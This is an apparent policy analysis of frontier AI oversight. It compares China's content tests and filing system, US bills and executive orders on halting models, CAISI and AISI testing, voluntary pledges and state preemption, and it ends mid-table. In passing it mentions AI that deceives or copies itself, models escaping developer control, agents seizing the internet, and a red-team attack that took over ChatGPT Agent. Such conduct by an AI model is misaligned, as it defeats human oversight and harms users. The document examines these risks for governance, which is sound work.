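TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, set out what a company should test. A recommended national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. The main tests in the 2024 document were:

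| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. Some of the test questions concern China's history and political system, so a model that always avoids these topics would fail.

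The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list omits help with making a pathogen and loss of control over a model, so a model could pose both dangers and still pass.

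### Approval by another name

The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record. In practice it works as an approval, because a covered service is not supposed to open to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it.

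The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, including 238 from that year, or nearly one per working day. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These counts don't show how strict the reviews are, because the regulator publishes the services that pass but not those that fail, withdraw or have to retrain their models first.

The system is also weaker for some frontier models than the term "approval requirement" suggests. The measures regulate services, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer that only uploads a model's weights for others to download must file first. The measures also require nothing before a company starts using a new model internally.

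### What Chinese standards say about extreme risks

Chinese standards mention the dangers that concern American and European legislators. TC260-003 tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the document has no test question or pass mark for this passage, so a company can't fail its assessment because of it.

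Chinese standards bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and expanded it in September 2025. The framework discusses extreme risks at more length, including loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. The content tests are also formally recommendations, but they have practical force because officials use them to judge filings.

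China could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its filing procedure without creating a new authority, because companies already submit their models for review before launch. But the reviews would take much longer. A few officials can check 1,000 answers for forbidden content fairly quickly, while testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen requires specialists and laboratory studies. The regulator could hardly do that for every chatbot at a rate of one per working day, so it would need a threshold for choosing which models to test. South Korea has such a threshold, but set it so high that its ministry had no models to examine when the law took effect.

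## Powers to stop a release: proposals in the US Congress

A release report can be useful even if no official has the power to act on it. Software makers can prepare for a model that finds security flaws, customers can choose another product, and legislators can learn which dangers need a law. But if a report published under California's SB 53 described a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the law would not give any official the power to delay the release. Several proposals in the US Congress would create such a power, but they differ on who would hold it.

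The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they split the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July.

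### What developers would have to report

The House version of the bill divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending. Companies in higher tiers must also meet all the requirements for the lower tiers.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A public report at each release, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Registration, a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, and summaries of risk from internal use |
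| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

Starting one year after enactment, a large developer would need a current statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Unlike a licence, the statement would not need an official's approval. It would list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but include no information about its models. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

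The release report resembles California's and is due at the same point. Unlike California, the bill requires a developer that redacts the public version to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons may postpone publishing the report, but must give it to the Under Secretary by the time of that release.

Large developers would have to summarise the catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule. The definition of an incident is also wider than California's, because it includes the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model even if nobody is hurt.

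Most violations of these duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a release report published 30 days late could cost a company up to $30 million. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not meet its duties with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

The licensed evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would report on each very large developer at least every six months. Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 June that a company's filters against biological misuse are too weak. The Under Secretary and the company would receive the report at the same time. The company would have until 15 June to tell the evaluator what it will do, and the evaluator would then have a week to judge whether that is enough. By 1 July the company would have to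 send its own account to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the evaluator's report.

The bill itself does not require the company to strengthen the filters, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The company may also release a new model during that month, because no release has to wait for an evaluator. The standard for evaluation is also fairly permissive. The evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass at a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail.

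An evaluator must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but the developer still hires it. The bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main sanction for careless work is losing the licence.

### Who could halt a model, and for how long

Section 8 of the House bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the agreement of the Under Secretary or a judge.

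The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for it. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

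For example, an order served in March 2027 might run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the company has to stop |
| 5 March | The company applies for a hearing, which it could have done until 11 March |
| 4 April | On the last permitted day, the Secretary upholds the order and issues a final one |
| 3 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

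The Secretary's department runs the hearing and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The company can't ask a court to review the decision until 4 April, 34 days after it had to stop, unless it claims that the power is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company ordinarily couldn't go to court. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the court can overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful.

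The word "imminent" limits the Secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or huge damage. Suppose a model has a one-in-fifty chance of contributing to a deadly attack in the next two years. The attack is not imminent in the everyday sense, but the risk is arguably present today. A court might still insist on the everyday meaning, because otherwise the word would add almost nothing. A drafter who wants that result should say that the *harm* must be imminent.

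Instead of removing a model from the market, the Secretary could order that it be restricted to certain users or allowed only while specified safeguards are running. For instance, if the Secretary had doubted OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, an order could have limited access to the model's advanced hacking abilities to approved testers.

Orders also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. An order can't do much about a model that people have already downloaded, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and those who knowingly act with them, which may not include everyone who has a copy.

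The power covers frontier developers of every size, but some of the reporting duties that would warn the Secretary apply only to very large developers. A very large developer's evaluator must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Alder, the invented laboratory with $4.5 billion in spending and little revenue, would have no licensed evaluator and would owe no quarterly summaries. Unless Alder had an incident to report, the Secretary might not learn about its model until the report published on release day, which would be too late for an order if Alder released the weights that day.

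### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already stopped frontier models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that these were the company's most advanced models and that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Four months earlier, the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon.

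Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends controlled goods or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that serves one model over the internet can't easily separate its customers and staff by nationality, so export limits may in practice restrict everyone's access.

The episode shows that the government could act without a new law, and the company complied. But export law wasn't designed to decide whether a model is too dangerous to use. It doesn't require officials to find a risk of mass casualties, and it has nothing like the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit or hearing. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court. A government could therefore use export law to halt a harmless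 model as well as a dangerous one.

The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. Federal officials, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, could still use export law. A provisional order could also easily cover a three-week suspension, so a company in Anthropic's position might still get its models back before any court had considered the case.

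### A judge instead of a minister

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, would require the government to persuade a judge before halting a model. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the casualty and damage thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill's list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

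The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and release reports, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the result.

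Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker on the power to halt a model. If experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary halt it while they argue. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the government convinces the judge, so doubtful evidence favours the developer.

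In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a third design. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relies on an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists, describes a *duty of care*, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, but had not decided how much power the government would have.

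Unlike a fixed set of reports, a duty of care covers failures that nobody listed in advance. But a company doesn't know what "reasonable" means until the Secretary or a court decides, and Reuters could not establish how the senators would define it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over the materials it needed. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway. As introduced, the bill would let a developer that cooperated fully release a model that did badly in the evaluation, unless Congress later added a standard for it to meet.

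Crowell & Moring also list the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The first would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, so some harm would have to happen first. The second would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Position in December 2026 |
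|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | In the House; Trahan is reworking it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, which Anthropic has said it will revise |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Unsettled, with a role for federal courts | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the evaluation | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
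| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, plans to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a general pause | Introduced in September 2026, not enacted |

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November, he talked about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

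The FRONTIER Act has made little more progress. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and said that the parts of the original draft could be combined for a vote in December. But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill in the table that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

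Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still lack the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate debate, and will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to suggest that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

### Whether officials should be able to block a model

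The case for a blocking power is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. A company may publish its report on time to avoid a fine, but a fine can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or end an epidemic. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

A power to halt releases also requires fewer staff than a duty to obtain approval. An agency that approves models must review every one, and each week of delay holds up a model that is probably harmless. An agency with a halting power intervenes only in the rare case of a dangerous model, but if it misses that model among the reports, the model is released. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft requires approval, so under both, inattention by officials is a greater danger than excessive caution.

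The Secretary would probably be faster than a judge, but the difference may be small. A court case that lasted weeks would be useless against AI agents that spread in hours, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that he feared AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Federal judges, however, can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and in urgent cases before hearing the other side. The main obstacle would be having the evidence ready, and a Secretary who wanted to act responsibly would need much the same evidence.

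Mistakes are likely under either design because officials would be forecasting events that have no precedent. Baker Botts point out that none of the incidents leading AI companies recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A wrongful halt would hurt the developer and every business that had built a product on the model. It could also reduce safety, because a model that finds security flaws helps defenders repair them. The evaluators must weigh such benefits, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to do so. There is good reason to act on a forecast, since waiting for a precedent could mean waiting for the first catastrophe, but the harm from a halt still has to be considered. Restricting certain users would often do much less harm than a full suspension.

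Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes political misuse a practical worry. The federal government acted against the company twice in five months. That doesn't prove either action was a punishment, but any company in a dispute with the administration would notice that the President can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. The FRONTIER Act has some protections. The Secretary must give reasons, notify Congress within three days, and rescind an order once the danger has passed, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The weak point is that a company could go up to 45 days without court review, and could lose a product launch to a rival in that time. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, while leaving them in force in the meantime, would protect the company without slowing the Secretary.

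Large companies might also capture the process by pressing officials to halt a smaller competitor's model or to leave their own alone. Anthropic's draft proposes that only a judge should be able to force a company to suspend its models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since the government had recently forced it to suspend its own models, but a judge is also harder to lobby than a Secretary, so the proposal may be good policy anyway. Conflicts of interest can arise inside government as well. In November, during a scandal over chip exports, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family had influenced his decisions. An investigation is not proof, but it illustrates the risk of leaving the decision to one person.

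The public would find it hard to judge these orders if they stayed secret. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, and part of the notice to Congress may be classified. A widely used model could therefore disappear for six weeks without an official explanation. Attackers might learn exactly what the model can do from published details, which is a fair reason to withhold those details but doesn't justify hiding the order's existence, the kind of risk or the expiry date.

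### Overriding state laws

Most of these proposals would also restrict the states through federal *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous, and told the Commerce Department to develop a policy for withholding certain broadband funds from states with such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The technology industry wants Congress to pass a statute because a statute can block state laws.

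Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years unless Congress renewed it, but the FRONTIER Act sets no time limit.

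Supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the US to fall behind China. For frontier safety, such a patchwork is still mostly a future risk, because the three states' laws are nearly identical.

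Opponents argue that states act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that preventing states from acting would be "a generational mistake", and the trade union federation AFL-CIO also objected. Some Democrats in Congress objected too, and the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They were responding to the earlier text, but the FRONTIER Act keeps the restriction on states, which critics disliked most, and removes its expiry date.

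The details of the FRONTIER Act give the opponents two more arguments. Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, whereas developers would have at least a year to publish the federal safety framework. In the meantime, no state could enforce its own framework requirement, on Trahan's office's reading. (A state might argue that a requirement already in force isn't "new".)

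The other problem is that the section prevents states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. If someone stole the weights of a specialised biological model below that threshold, the developer could tell nobody without breaching any federal duty under the bill, and the state where the theft happened could not require a report.

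Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and its October draft would override some state laws. The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as strong, which its critics dispute. Giving up its own laws is worthwhile for a state only if the federal law does at least as much. As written, the FRONTIER Act does more than California's law because it adds audits, minimum requirements and the power to stop a release. But all three depend on an Under Secretary's office that doesn't exist yet and on a Secretary willing to act.

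Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. Federal law would then set a minimum standard, and California could still require testing during training. Developers would lose the single set of rules they were promised, although they could usually satisfy every state by following the strictest state's law. The bill would also have to define "less stringent". A state law that required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one respect and weaker in another. Comparing the laws duty by duty would preserve the 24-hour deadline, whereas comparing them as a whole would leave a court to decide whether faster reporting outweighs the lack of audits.

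## Voluntary guidance compared with binding duties and the EU Code

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the federal government has to rely mostly on arrangements that developers can decline. An arrangement is *voluntary* if the law sets no penalty for declining it. A company that declines could still lose government contracts, fail to meet a condition that agencies set for their suppliers, or annoy officials who have other powers over it. Unlike a fine, this kind of pressure doesn't require the government to publish a rule in advance or prove that the company broke it.

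The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary by this definition, but a developer that declines it must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The main American scheme is not backed by a similar statute, so a developer that declines it has no legal duty to meet in its place.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The American scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. (Some accounts put the signing in May, probably because he postponed a ceremony that month hours before it was due to start, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.) The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps:

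1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
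4. The developer and the government together select those partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order's trigger is a capability threshold, but the benchmark is secret, so a developer can't tell from its own tests whether its model has crossed the threshold. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

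The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, 61 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also meet the order's terms, and the order does not require it to wait for the results. An earlier draft set the maximum at 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

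Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but the clause doesn't prevent them from using a different law to hold back a model. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority, and under a third, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

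### Whether developers could refuse

By the definition above, the order is voluntary. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, welcomed it on the day Trump signed it (Fortune, 2026). Events over the following weeks make it less clear that they are free to refuse.

Within two weeks, the export-control directive had led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" but considered cooperation the best way to get wider access approved.

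Think tanks on the right and the left drew the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. This fairly describes OpenAI's position in June, but the pressure didn't come through the order's procedure. The administration didn't finish the framework for that procedure until August. Officials could have pressed OpenAI in the same way even if Trump had never signed the order.

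OpenAI later let the government review Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review wasn't mandatory, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He may have thought the review useful, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to agree, because the government had just stopped a rival's models.

Cooperating with testing doesn't guarantee good treatment by the government either. Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024, but the Pentagon still designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The designation wasn't about declining a model test, but it showed other developers what could happen to them in a dispute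 with the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines as the building blocks of a "shadow AI policy".

### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework to selected companies, and the White House had no plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

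Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Officials would then be testing something close to the final product, but would have less time to act on the results.

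The framework excludes open models. This is a serious gap because a review before release is the last chance to examine an open model while its developer can still withhold it.

The secrecy also harms companies. In Nolan's report for Fortune (2026), critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. A company that takes part in the discussions knows what security the government expects, and one that becomes a trusted partner may get a powerful model before its competitors do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. That could matter to a developer that also wants Britain's testers to examine its model.

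Keeping test questions secret is easier to justify than keeping rules secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But publishing the definition, the length of the review and the criteria for trusted partners would not reveal the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would fit within a voluntary scheme.

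The NSA wants its testing to cover all AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Without a list of participants, customers and investors can't reward a developer for joining or ask another why it stayed out.

### Testing agreements and international pledges

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs a separate testing programme. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements from 2024. Meta is not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware describes them as every major US frontier laboratory.

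CAISI tests for chemical and biological dangers as well as cyber abilities, so its scope is wider than the June order's. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Its evaluators can also work in classified environments and test models again after release. But Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis.

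Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither body has the legal power to demand an unreleased model.

Other arrangements ask for promises or information instead of access:

- **Seoul.** In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Four more companies joined later.
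- **Hiroshima.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since 2025 published companies' answers to a questionnaire based on a G7 code of conduct. The answers describe a company's general practices, so the release of a new model doesn't trigger a new report.
- **Japan.** The AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI and lets the government investigate harms and give advice. It sets no fines, so the duty is legally binding in form but voluntary by the definition used here.

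The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers companies' internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive their reports.

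None of these reports has to go to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits of very different quality. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines will make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to do, if someone announces the result.

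In November, six governments and ten companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings of threats, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a plan for a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let readers compare models. California's law doesn't require release reports to follow a common format.

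Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such agreements will never work without regulators to follow them up, because "it hasn't worked before".

### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies' conduct so far partly supports him. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

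The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, since details could help a thief, so the 17% probably understates actual security. It is a better measure of how far outsiders can check the promise, and most of the companies did badly on that.

It is easier to judge whether a company published its safety documents on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but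 took about six.

The companies' voluntary promises were loose enough to allow their excuses for not reporting. California's law would require a report for an "experimental" release unless the developer gave outsiders the model mainly for testing, which is hard to claim when the model is offered to paying subscribers. Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model under the law would depend on its training compute, not on how advanced OpenAI considered it.

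A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But the pledge mattered most when a competitor was close or ahead, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its own threshold.

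California's SB 53 was already in force and didn't prevent the change, because the law lets each company decide what to promise. The EU Code is stricter in this respect, because a signatory must act on risks it finds unacceptable even if a competitor is ahead.

This record doesn't show that companies would comply better with binding duties. Nobody has yet produced comparable scores for compliance with California's law, and a company could treat that law as casually as it treated the White House promises, but the Attorney General could then sue a large developer.

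### What voluntary schemes do well

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. The administration had a framework to show companies about two months after the June order, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. But an executive order can end just as quickly, as President Biden's reporting rules did in January 2025.

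Developers may also voluntarily give government testers access that a statute doesn't require. California requires a written report, while CAISI receives unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with another attack to take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Officials would have learned much less from a release report, which would also have done little to help OpenAI find the flaws.

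Evaluating models also trains the officials who do it. After 40 evaluations, CAISI's staff are better placed to judge a developer's report than an office with no testing experience. But political disputes can disrupt this expertise. In spring 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, held the post for only four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked.

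Companies may speak more openly when an admission can't lead to a fine. A developer can tell a tester that its filters fail on one kind of question and get help fixing them, but its lawyers will want to approve anything it tells an enforcement agency. A binding law can preserve some of this openness by separating the people who receive reports from those who impose penalties. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator that licenses them.

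The developers most willing to open their models to the government are probably the more careful ones, so under a voluntary scheme the government learns least about the developers that worry it most. In 2023, leading developers agreed in Britain to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute any such access. More companies have cooperated since then without a law requiring it, but they could also stop.

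Voluntary practices can become a basis for legislation, as companies' own safety frameworks did for California's law. The White House accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

### Five instruments compared

The table gives the main pre-release duty or request in each instrument. The FRONTIER Act appears as introduced.

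| Instrument | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Moment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signing the Code, for a model with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Model Report with test results, safeguards and the reasons why the risks are acceptable | EU AI Office, confidentially | By release, with some extensions | None under the Code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
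| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for the risk summaries | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | The public | On or before release | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, the most advanced technology and a widespread, significant risk | Results of risk management and incident planning | Minister of Science and ICT | No known deadline tied to release | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order to comply |
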